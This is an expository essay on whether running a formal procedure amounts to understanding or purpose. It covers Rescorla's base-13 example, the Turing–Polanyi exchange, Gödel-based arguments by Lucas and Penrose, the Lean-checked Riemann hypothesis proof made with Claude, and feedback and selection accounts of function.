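# Can formal computation capture understanding and purpose?

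## The question and the ideas it rests on

A computer program is a list of instructions for handling symbols. People write programs for some purpose and read the results as numbers, words or chess moves, while the machine sorts and replaces the symbols according to their shape. Since the 1930s, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have disagreed about what follows from this. Some hold that a machine running the right program would understand things in the same sense that people do. Others hold that every program gets its meaning and purpose from the people who write and use it, so no program could amount to understanding by itself.

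### One run, two readings

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without remainder. Euclid's method finds it by repeated division. The first step is to divide the first number by the second. If there is no remainder, the second number is the answer. Otherwise, the second number replaces the first, the remainder replaces the second, and the process repeats.

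Suppose a program that computes greatest common divisors receives the numerals "115" and "20" and prints "5". In base 10, the answer is correct. In base 13, where the positions of a numeral count ones, thirteens and 169s, "115" is the number 187 and "20" is the number 26. Their greatest common divisor is 1, so the same output is wrong. The example is adapted from the philosopher Michael Rescorla's *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013).

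A later version, by Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, has two machines that are exact physical duplicates. One belongs to a society that writes numbers in base 10, the other to a society that writes them in base 13. Both go through the same steps, and in base 13 every step is wrong, not only the last:

| Division | Remainder written | Read in base 10 | Read in base 13 |
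|---|---|---|---|
| "115" by "20" | "15" | 115 by 20 leaves 15: right | 187 by 26 leaves 5, not 18: wrong |
| "20" by "15" | "5" | 20 by 15 leaves 5: right | 26 by 18 leaves 8, not 5: wrong |
| "15" by "5" | "0" | 15 by 5 leaves 0: right | 18 by 5 leaves 3, not 0: wrong |

Since the machines have the same marks, rules and circuits, none of these can explain why one machine is right and the other wrong. The difference lies in how the two societies use them.

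Every step comes out as true arithmetic in base 10, but this doesn't establish that the machine works in base 10, because a badly built base-13 machine could have exactly these rules. Some machines also fit several readings equally well. Rescorla (2007), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, describes a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. Some textbooks let *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n*, so that a single stroke can mean zero, and then the same machine computes 2*n* + 1. Others use *n* + 1 strokes for inputs and *n* strokes for outputs, which gives 2*n* + 2. Three strokes in and six strokes out may therefore mean that 3 went to 6, that 2 went to 5 or that 2 went to 6. To say which function the machine computes, one has to specify how to read the strokes.

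The computer scientist William Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, objects that real machines store the number base they use. The programming language Common Lisp has one setting for the base in which it reads numerals and another for the base in which it prints them. With both set to 13, the program reads "115" as 187, converts it to an internal binary code and gets the right answer. Two machines with different settings would therefore not be physical duplicates. This is a fair point about engineering, and it shows that part of the interpretation can be stored in the machine. But it doesn't apply to a simpler machine with no such setting, and it doesn't explain what makes the internal binary pattern stand for 187.

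### The terms

A formal procedure, or algorithm, is a finite set of explicit rules that a person or a machine applies to symbols by their shape alone. Euclid's method, written out for digits, is an example. Syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, including the fact that "20" consists of a "2" followed by a "0". Semantics covers what the symbols mean, including whether "20" stands for twenty or for twenty-six. Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that performs it, such as the relation between Euclid's method and a laptop that carries it out.

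A purpose, or goal, is what an activity is for, and it determines what counts as success or failure. Rapaport recalls a demonstration in which a program directed a robot to pick up and stack blocks. The robot missed a block that was slightly out of place, but by the program's rules nothing had gone wrong, and it went on executing its instructions perfectly. Similarly, a function is what a part or process is for. A heart is supposed to pump blood, so it malfunctions if it doesn't.

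People disagree about whether a purpose is part of an algorithm or only a label on it. In *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), the computer scientist Robin Hill argues that it is part of the algorithm. She holds that an algorithm has the form "in order to accomplish G, do P", and that "do P" alone omits the goal. In a later essay, Hill compares algorithms with what Kant called the practical part of a science, which states a possible end and gives imperatives for reaching it.

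Rapaport disagrees, using Brian Hayes's example of ants that pile up their dead. An ant carrying nothing picks up a dead ant when it comes across one, and an ant already carrying a dead ant puts it down beside the next one it finds. An observer may find it useful to say that the ants are making a graveyard, but no ant needs the idea of a graveyard. The same steps can also serve two purposes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, taking up a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined one computer simulating the Six-Day War and another playing chess, with internal states that match step for step. Rapaport seems right that blind rule-following is enough to carry out a procedure, but the steps alone do not determine whether the outcome is a checkmate or a military victory.

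Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief or a word is. It differs from intending to act, since hopes and fears have it just as intentions do (*Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) includes a street map and a car's fuel gauge among its examples. The needle's position is about the fuel in the tank only because people built the gauge and read it that way. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing does not get from something else in this way, and the usual candidate is a thought, such as the driver's belief that the tank is nearly empty. The printed "5" has derived intentionality at most. The dispute is over whether anything inside a computer could have the original kind.

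Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is sufficient for having a mind, or at least for understanding. On this view, if a program captured what goes on in a child who follows a story, a computer running that program would follow the story too. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the philosopher John Haugeland's motto for the idea: take care of the syntax, and the semantics will take care of itself.

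Related views go by similar names. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes a cluster of positions which agree that the mind is a computing system but disagree about what kind. Some posit sentence-like inner symbols, and others posit networks of simple units resembling neurons. These are claims about how human minds work. Rapaport, in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, makes a weaker claim, that cognition is computable, meaning that some family of algorithms produces what minds produce, whether or not brains work by running them. He still concludes that anything running those algorithms would really think. Critics can accept that cognition is computable and still reject this conclusion.

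### The argument and the three claims in it

The critics' arguments differ in detail, but in general form they run as follows.

1. A formal procedure applies rules to symbols by their shape alone.
2. Shapes and rules do not settle which problems are worth working on.
3. Nor do they settle what the symbols stand for, and so whether a given run is correct.
4. People supply both the problem and the reading, out of their own purposes.
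5. A system cannot come to supply them for itself unless it already wants or means something, and running a procedure does not give it that.
6. Understanding requires a grasp of what one's symbols stand for and what one's activity is for.
7. Therefore running a formal procedure, whichever one it is, is not sufficient for understanding.

The conclusion applies only to computation. A robot with a body, a history and needs does more than run a procedure, and the argument leaves open whether such a robot could understand. The argument's premises draw on three claims that need separate support.

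The task claim (premise 2) is that a procedure works on a problem already stated and cannot settle which problems are worth stating. Euclid's method, for example, finds common divisors but cannot determine whether they are worth finding. The interpretation claim (premise 3) is that what a procedure's states stand for, and therefore whether it computes correctly, depends on how someone uses it. The base-13 society is an example. The acquisition claim (premise 5) is that a system must already want or mean something before its symbols can gain meaning. This claim concerns symbol grounding, the way a system's symbols come to have meaning for the system itself and not only for its users.

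A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Only the task claim is true if every procedure needs somebody to set it a problem, but inner states stand for whatever regularly causes them, even without a user or any wants. Only the interpretation claim is true if marks mean just what some user does with them, but a program can pick out the conjectures most worth a mathematician's time, and a robot that at first wanted nothing can learn through practice to steer itself with its own marks. Only the acquisition claim is true if things gain meaning only in a creature with needs, but causes in the creature's surroundings, rather than anyone's use, fix what each of its states stands for, and a formal learning rule can work out from those needs that finding water is today's problem. Some of these combinations may be far-fetched, but none is contradictory, so evidence for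 one claim is not yet evidence for the others.

Different findings would also count against them. The task claim would be weakened if a procedure arrived, without prompting, at problems that people independently judged worth posing. Critics would ask where the procedure got its standard of worth. If the designers had written it in, critics would say that the designers had chosen the problems. That reply has some force, but if it covers every starting point, it also implies that people don't choose their problems, since they begin from drives and schooling they did not choose. A fair test would have to fix in advance how much the designers may supply. Hayes's ants do not help here, because they show only that a procedure can run without a grasp of its goal, and somebody else may still have to pick that goal.

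Defeating the interpretation claim would require computations whose correctness depends only on the physical system. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends a view of this kind, that two physically identical systems under the same laws of nature must have the same computational structure, whatever their surroundings. Defenders of this view can say that the two societies' machines compute the same thing and that one society misreads the result. According to the paper, the dominant view is the opposite one, that surroundings matter.

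Rescorla's example gives the interpretation claim much of its appeal, but he accepts the claim only for some programs. His counterexample is an elevator controller with four buttons and four states (door open or closed, on the first or second floor). A physical elevator implements that program if it moves between those states as the program prescribes, and the states need not represent anything. Rescorla thinks Euclid's method is different because its instructions mention numbers, and a system can follow them only if it represents numbers. So the claim that all computation depends on interpretation looks too broad, but the elevator example doesn't count against a narrower claim about programs that deal with numbers, words or other things outside the machine.

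Any successful theory that explains original intentionality in simpler terms would refute the acquisition claim. Speaks lists several attempts. One says that an inner state stands for what would cause it under ideal conditions. Another says that it stands for what it varied with during a learning period, and a third says that it stands for the condition whose presence it has the biological function of indicating. According to Speaks, most recent philosophers think that some explanation of original intentionality must be available, but they have produced many rival theories and no agreement. The critic can also reply to the theory based on biological function. If having a function counts as having a purpose, then purpose still came before meaning, and the dispute becomes whether having a function amounts to wanting anything.

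### Behavior, understanding and consciousness

We can ask three separate questions about a computer: whether it can behave as if it understood, whether it understands, and whether it is conscious. People often argue about them as if they were one. Colombo lists understanding and consciousness as separate grounds for doubting computational theories of mind, and an anecdote of Rapaport's shows why they should stay separate. He once had to teach a class to use spreadsheets, which he had never used. His assistant told him to type a number in one cell, a number in a second and a formula in a third, and he did so with no idea that he was adding. He was conscious the whole time and followed the steps correctly, but he did not understand what they did until she told him.

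The numbered argument is about understanding, so a critic can accept that a machine behaves faultlessly and still deny that it understands. John Searle did this in 1980 with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Others doubt that there is much left to ask once the behavior is good enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett holds that no engine can run on meanings, but that engines running on syntax can approximate such an engine quite satisfactorily. If that is also true of brains, the critics are asking computers for something that people don't have either. Consciousness matters to the argument only for authors who think understanding depends on it. Even they need something more than consciousness, since Rapaport was conscious when he used his spreadsheet and still did not know that he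 was adding.

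## Formal proof and the people who use it, from 1936

### Turing's clerk

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing took such a person as his model in *On Computable Numbers* (1936). The paper dealt with a problem that the mathematician David Hilbert had made famous, which was whether there is a definite method for telling if any given formula of logic has a proof. To show that there is none, Turing first had to say what a definite method is, and he did so by asking what a clerk with a pencil and squared paper needs in order to calculate.

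The clerk can work on a long strip of squares instead of a whole page. Finitely many symbols are enough, and in an infinite stock some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing's example was that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk also has only finitely many "states of mind". The work then breaks down into small steps. In each step, the clerk changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may change state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state determine the next step.

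A finite table can therefore describe the clerk by giving, for each state and symbol, the mark to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine that follows the table will write whatever the clerk would have written. Turing showed that a note could replace the state of mind, since a clerk who stopped work after every step could leave written instructions for how to go on. He also described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own strip and imitates that machine. No machine of this kind can solve Hilbert's problem.

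The table doesn't include the reason for the calculation. A clerk could make the same marks whether working out wages or tides. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose Cambridge lectures Turing had attended in 1939, later wrote: "Turing's 'Machines'. These machines are humans who calculate." The remark is correct about where the analysis came from. It can also mean that only people calculate, and that a device going through the same motions calculates only when somebody uses it to. The origin of the analysis can't establish this second claim, since a description drawn from people may also fit other things.

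Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) treats mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. In a footnote that Blum (2010) points to in *Michael Polanyi*, Turing sets aside "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". The task claim is about this faculty, but in setting it aside Turing was not admitting that no machine could have it.

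### The Manchester discussion of 1949

On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department at the University of Manchester held a discussion on minds and computing machines. Turing was there, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved into social studies and philosophy. A member of the department took rough minutes, which now appear as *The Mind and the Computing Machine* under the names of Turing and others.

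Polanyi had written a paper for the occasion, which Blum published with the minutes. It began from the logician Kurt Gödel's discovery that a formal system of arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. When we prove that a formula is undecidable, Polanyi wrote, we reflect on the proof, see that the formula is true and add it to our axioms. We can repeat this forever, and he concluded that only a mind could do so. He called this argument conclusive. Someone, possibly Turing, wrote objections in the margins of his copy. One was that we can also formalize the language we use to talk about the system.

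Newman made a similar reply at the meeting. He said the Gödel cases follow a definite rule, so a machine can produce them. He was right that a program can take the axioms of a system, print the undecidable formula, add it to the axioms and start again. But the formula is sure to be true only if the system is free of contradictions, and printing the formula doesn't show that the system is. Newman also thought that logic could not settle the question about minds and machines. In his view, the question rested on a belief that machines can't do anything radically new, which people should test by experiment. The interesting question for him was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

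Polanyi answered that the "semantic function" lies outside the formalizable system. The minutes don't explain the phrase, but he explained it in his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where he argued that a formal system works as a system of proof only because somebody identifies its symbols, knows what they mean, takes its axioms to assert something and accepts its proofs as showing something. This is a form of the interpretation claim, and it has some support from ordinary life. In a 1949 paper, Polanyi recalled attempts in France and Switzerland to tie judges strictly to a legal code. They failed because no rule can settle all its own applications, and a further rule for applying it would have the same problem.

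After a break, Emmet listed some questions for the group, and someone asked whether it was possible to put a purpose into a machine. Turing said that trial and error could do it, and that purpose is "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". Wolfe Mays, who was present, later objected that such a device has a purpose only because a human has programmed it in. Turing also suggested a machine that takes problems as its objectives, where the rules for dealing with a problem differ from the objective itself. He compared this with a person doing a sum on a blackboard, who consciously follows a method of addition while their nerve cells follow rules the person knows nothing about.

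Polanyi took Turing to mean that one could eventually specify the semantic function too. He objected that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing replied that although nobody had specified the mind yet, this didn't show that it was impossible. He said it would be impossible to find out what program someone had put into even quite a simple machine.

Turing developed this reply in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to new numbers from its earlier ones. He also distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behavior, the laws of nature applied to a human body. People have no complete set of rules of conduct, but laws of behavior may still govern what they do. Turing also pointed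 out that people had asserted, but not proven, that the human intellect is free from the limits Gödel's theorem places on machines.

Polanyi came to describe the difference in terms of commitment. According to Blum, he argued in a 1950 paper that "universal validity" applies only where a person is committed to something as valid, and he sent Turing a copy with his thanks. *Personal Knowledge* applies this to machines, holding that a thing is a machine only for someone who relies on it for a purpose. A boiler that bursts obeys the laws of physics but fails by a standard of what boilers are supposed to do, and in Polanyi's view that standard expresses what some person holds to be right.

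Turing's distinction between conduct and behavior doesn't answer this. We might use laws of behavior to predict every mark a clerk makes, including the mistakes, and still not know which marks are mistakes. However, the same is true of the laws that govern the clerk's brain. If people can have standards even though their nerve cells only obey natural laws, we can't rule out standards in a machine just because its parts also only obey natural laws. Polanyi needs a further reason for thinking that only persons are capable of commitment.

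### Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Penrose

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns formal systems that contain basic arithmetic and whose axioms a procedure can recognize. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, then there is an arithmetical sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency for the second half, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

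Gödel's proof assigns a number to every formula and every proof in a formal system F. The relation between a proof and the formula it proves then becomes a relation between numbers, which F can express. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly if no number encodes a proof of G. If F proved G, some number would encode that proof. F could prove this by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, which makes G true.

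The philosopher John Lucas used this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has the following steps:

1. If a mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that this mind can establish.
2. F is consistent and contains basic arithmetic.
3. So F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G.
4. The mind can see that G is true.
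5. So F does not match the mind after all, and the same goes for any other system that someone might propose.

The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mind must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete description of the mind's own mathematical powers, and such a description might be far too long for anyone to survey. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960.

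Lucas replied that a contradiction allows one to prove anything, and people plainly don't accept everything. They give up contradictions when they find them, so he regarded their errors as lapses rather than signs of an inconsistent system. But people can only give up contradictions they have found. The logician Gottlob Frege thought his axioms were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A more recent case involves Lean, a programming language used to check mathematical proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof. At Manchester, Turing described a mechanism that would let a machine, too, go back from a contradiction to whatever had led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this kind of thing, and Turing answered, "yes – mathematicians".

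Paul Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) concludes that the argument shows at most that if I am a machine, I can't both know which machine I am and know that it proves only truths. This is a limit on self-knowledge, but a machine could have that limit.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a version based on Turing's work in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. A takes two numbers, *q* and *n*, and is sound, so it stops only if computation number *q*, applied to *n*, runs forever. When both inputs are the same number, A is a computation on a single number, so it has its own place in the list of computations, say number *k*. If A stopped when given *k* and *k*, computation *k* applied to *k* would run forever. But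 that computation is A itself, running on *k* and *k*, so A would both stop and run forever. Hence A never stops on this input. We have therefore established that this computation runs forever, although A cannot establish it.

Each step follows, but we rely on A being sound. Penrose was careful about this and concluded only that mathematicians do not find truths by a procedure they could know to be sound. They might still be using one that is sound but too complicated for anyone to recognize as such, or one that occasionally goes wrong. Penrose thought both options implausible. He doubted, for instance, that natural selection would have given our ancestors an unknowable procedure for advanced mathematics. This doubt is reasonable, but it is a judgment about evolution and not part of the proof.

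In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gives a second argument, meant to work without knowing that any particular procedure is sound. Suppose I am the system F. I trust my own mathematical beliefs, so I conclude that whatever follows from F together with "I am F" is true. This larger system also has a Gödel sentence, which I can now see is true. But the larger system was supposed to contain everything I could conclude by supposing I am F, so Penrose infers that I am not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the assumption that I know I am sound. For a reasoner who can think about its own beliefs, that assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument does not necessarily show that I am not a machine.

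The argument about purposes doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a procedure can decide every sentence of an arithmetic that has addition but no multiplication. The system is complete, so it has no Gödel sentence, but its rules still don't determine whether a question about sums is worth asking or whether the count in a row of strokes starts at zero. Even if Lucas is right that minds can establish more truths than any formal system, that wouldn't explain how they come to care about proving them. Polanyi therefore weakened his case by starting with Gödel, since his remarks about judges and about accepting a proof would stand even if every system of arithmetic were complete.

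### The Riemann hypothesis, 2026

People often make a looser claim than Lucas's, that whatever the logic allows, finding a deep proof takes insight, and insight is not algorithmic. Newman had wanted to test ideas like this by experiment. The best test so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model.

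The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

People chose this problem. Mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge told an interviewer in 2014 that solving it was his dream. The proof therefore doesn't count against the task claim, but it gives the claim little support, because nobody had asked Claude to pick a problem. Claude did help choose which smaller questions to try next within the project, although a critic can say that those questions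 mattered only because of the large one.

Alpöge and Claude shared the work on the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, which covers about six weeks from 6 October. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes one step. Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related statement uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out that the chain's length had to be the square root of *X* for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge added that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account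 of them "might make zero sense".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks many people have misread the result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argues that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have produced it alone. He is right about the guidance, so the proof was not a test of a machine working by itself. But this doesn't save the claim about insight, because if Alpöge cannot yet explain some of the decisive steps, they can't have come from his own grasp of them.

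Claude is as much a formal procedure as Euclid's method, because a model of this kind is a program that does arithmetic on stored numbers, with some chance in the choice of each word. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls modern AI models fuzzy and statistical, in contrast to the hyper-literal software that checks proofs. That contrast is real, but it describes how the programs behave. Defining insight to require understanding would make the claim safe, but the claim would then no longer be about what algorithms can find.

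The proof does not affect the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, since neither implies that a machine could not prove this particular theorem. It uses only Lean's standard axioms, so a program listing every possible Lean proof in order would eventually have reached it. Turing said in 1939 that such searches replace ingenuity with patience. No exhaustive search could have finished in the weeks that Claude and Alpöge took.

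### Is it the right statement?

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a version for people to read. Lean can check that each step follows from the ones before, but not whether the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way of writing this in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny made seven small files, six of them with hidden flaws or tricks, to see which checks would catch them. Three of the six passed every automated check of the proof, and only someone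 reading the statements and definitions would notice what was wrong.

The statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It excludes the known zeros by the formula −2(*n* + 1), where *n* is a natural number. Starting *n* at 0 gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. If a reader started *n* at 1, the formula would miss −2, and the same symbols would express a false statement.

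The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks, completed within a day:

| Question | How people settled it |
|---|---|
| Does Mathlib's statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement and not another? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
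| Is each step valid? | Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could be derived from the theorem. This test is useful because a wrongly worded hypothesis would probably not have the right consequences, but somebody still has to know what the equivalent statements mean.

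All this supports a modest form of the interpretation claim. Lean's rules determine whether a string of symbols has a proof, but the practice of mathematicians determines whether that string states the Riemann hypothesis. A formal proof can also be evidence about meaning. Xena discusses an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional cases carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the program proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made it false. These cases show that a reader has to know what mathematicians mean, but not that the reader must be human. Whether an AI system can have that knowledge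 is part of the dispute.

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians have learned almost no mathematics from the proof. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks. Three days earlier, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of AI models, had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Polanyi thought that a proof works only when somebody acknowledges that it demonstrates something. Mathematicians have acknowledged this one, but for now they rely on the checkers and on a short statement they can read, and have not followed the argument itself.

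## Purposes explained by feedback, selection and reward, from 1943

### Feedback

Polanyi held that a machine has a purpose only for a person who relies on it. Six years before he debated with Turing in Manchester, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow had argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines are purposeful in themselves. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

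The essay counts behavior as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Many machines don't qualify. People design roulette wheels to have no goal, a clock moves in an orderly way but not toward any final condition, and someone can fire a gun at random. A homing torpedo qualifies because signals from the target steer it. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which the difference between the machine's present state and its goal controls the machine in a way that reduces the difference.

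A household thermostat works like this too. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C. A temperature-sensitive part closes a switch, and the heater runs. The heat warms the same part, which opens the switch at about 20 °C. If a window blows open and the room cools, the switch closes again.

Feedback can also make errors grow if the corrections are too strong. Suppose a torpedo points 8 degrees to the left of its target. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each correction instead turns the torpedo by two and a half times the error, it swings to 12 degrees right, then 18 left, then 27 right, and it misses. Rosenblueth and his coauthors noticed a similar failure in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. At rest these patients show no obvious problem, but when they lift a glass of water, the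 hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

The same mechanism explains the torpedo's success and both kinds of failure. It also removes an old objection, that explaining things by their purposes requires a future event to cause a present one, because the torpedo turns in response to signals that have already reached it.

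Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 essay's definitions. The essay defined behavior as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object would be behaving if other things moved around it. It also left "correlation" undefined, and Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relation. On that reading, a runaway locomotive that ends up against the buffers has reached a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object".

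The locomotive is a problem for the broad definition of purpose, but not for the narrower one that requires feedback, since no error signal guides it to the buffers. A marble in a bowl is a harder problem for feedback accounts. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes how later authors looked for two signs that a system has a goal: it can reach a particular state from many starting points, and it returns to that state after a disturbance. The system that keeps mammalian blood at about 90% water shows both signs. When the proportion of water changes, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it. But the marble shows both signs too, because it rolls back to the bottom from wherever someone pushes it.

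The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases with extra conditions, and Bedau found a counterexample to each version he considered. If a system with a goal must depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the band's temperature both affect it. If the system must have two independent forces that restore its state, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds to the blood but not to the other. Bedau argues that these definitions fail because they describe where a system tends to go but leave out value, meaning whether going there is good.

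If marbles have goals in a thin sense, then goals are so common that having one brings a machine no closer to understanding anything. The account also has trouble with malfunctions. Suppose a bent part makes a thermostat hold the room at 25 °C while the dial reads 20. The thermostat returns the room to 25 after every disturbance, so by the feedback test its goal is 25 and nothing is wrong with it. Its physical behavior doesn't show what it is supposed to do, just as the adding machine's behavior doesn't show whether it is doing sums in base 10 or doing them badly in base 13.

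Goals that do not exist are another problem for the feedback explanation. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that a system needs signals from a goal at some time to attain it. Alchemists searched for centuries for the philosopher's stone, but it did not exist, so no signals could come from it. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object, and gave the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat can't be reducing its distance from a mouse that isn't there.

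One reply uses the thermostat, which may run all winter in a drafty house that never reaches 20 °C. The setting controls the heater even though the goal state never exists. The alchemist might similarly have an inner state that stands in for the missing stone. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what makes one inner state a setting for 20 °C and another a thought about a stone. The thermostat's setting is for 20 °C because people marked the dial that way.

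So the feedback account doesn't answer the interpretation claim. It doesn't answer the task claim either, because it explains how a system reaches a goal but not why the system has that goal. People choose the temperature and the torpedo's target. Producing purposes in things that want nothing doesn't clearly refute the acquisition claim, because if a marble has such purposes too, critics can fairly say that they meant something else by "purpose".

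### Selection

In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that we can find out what a thing is for by asking why it is there. His definition has two parts. The function of *X* is *Z* if:

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*, and
2. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make noise, so a heart is for pumping. The same definition covers things that people make. Someone put the thermostat on the wall because devices of that kind hold a room at the temperature on the dial, so we can call the one with the bent part faulty.

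Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's definition in 1976. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping chlorine knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it released the gas, and the gas is a consequence of the leak, so by Wright's definition the leak's function is to knock out scientists. The definition also has difficulty with parts that never work, because a deformed heart that never pumped cannot be there because of anything it does.

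Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids both problems by defining a thing's function by its ancestors. A heart is a copy, by way of genes, of earlier hearts. What Millikan calls its proper function is whatever those earlier hearts did that helps explain why hearts still exist. A deformed heart has this function because it comes from the same line, and the leak has none because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks. A thing can also have a function it rarely fulfills. A sperm cell's function is to fertilize an egg, even though almost none do and even if there is no egg.

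Millikan extended this to meaning. A signal has a producer that makes it and a consumer that does something in response. When a honeybee dances in the hive, other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the dance. In the past this helped bees only if there was nectar where they went. So the dance stands for the place where the nectar is, and a dance that sends bees to an empty field is false. More generally, past successes explain why consumers went on using a kind of signal, and the signal stands for the condition those successes required. The bees don't need to know any of this, and no outside user has to interpret the dance.

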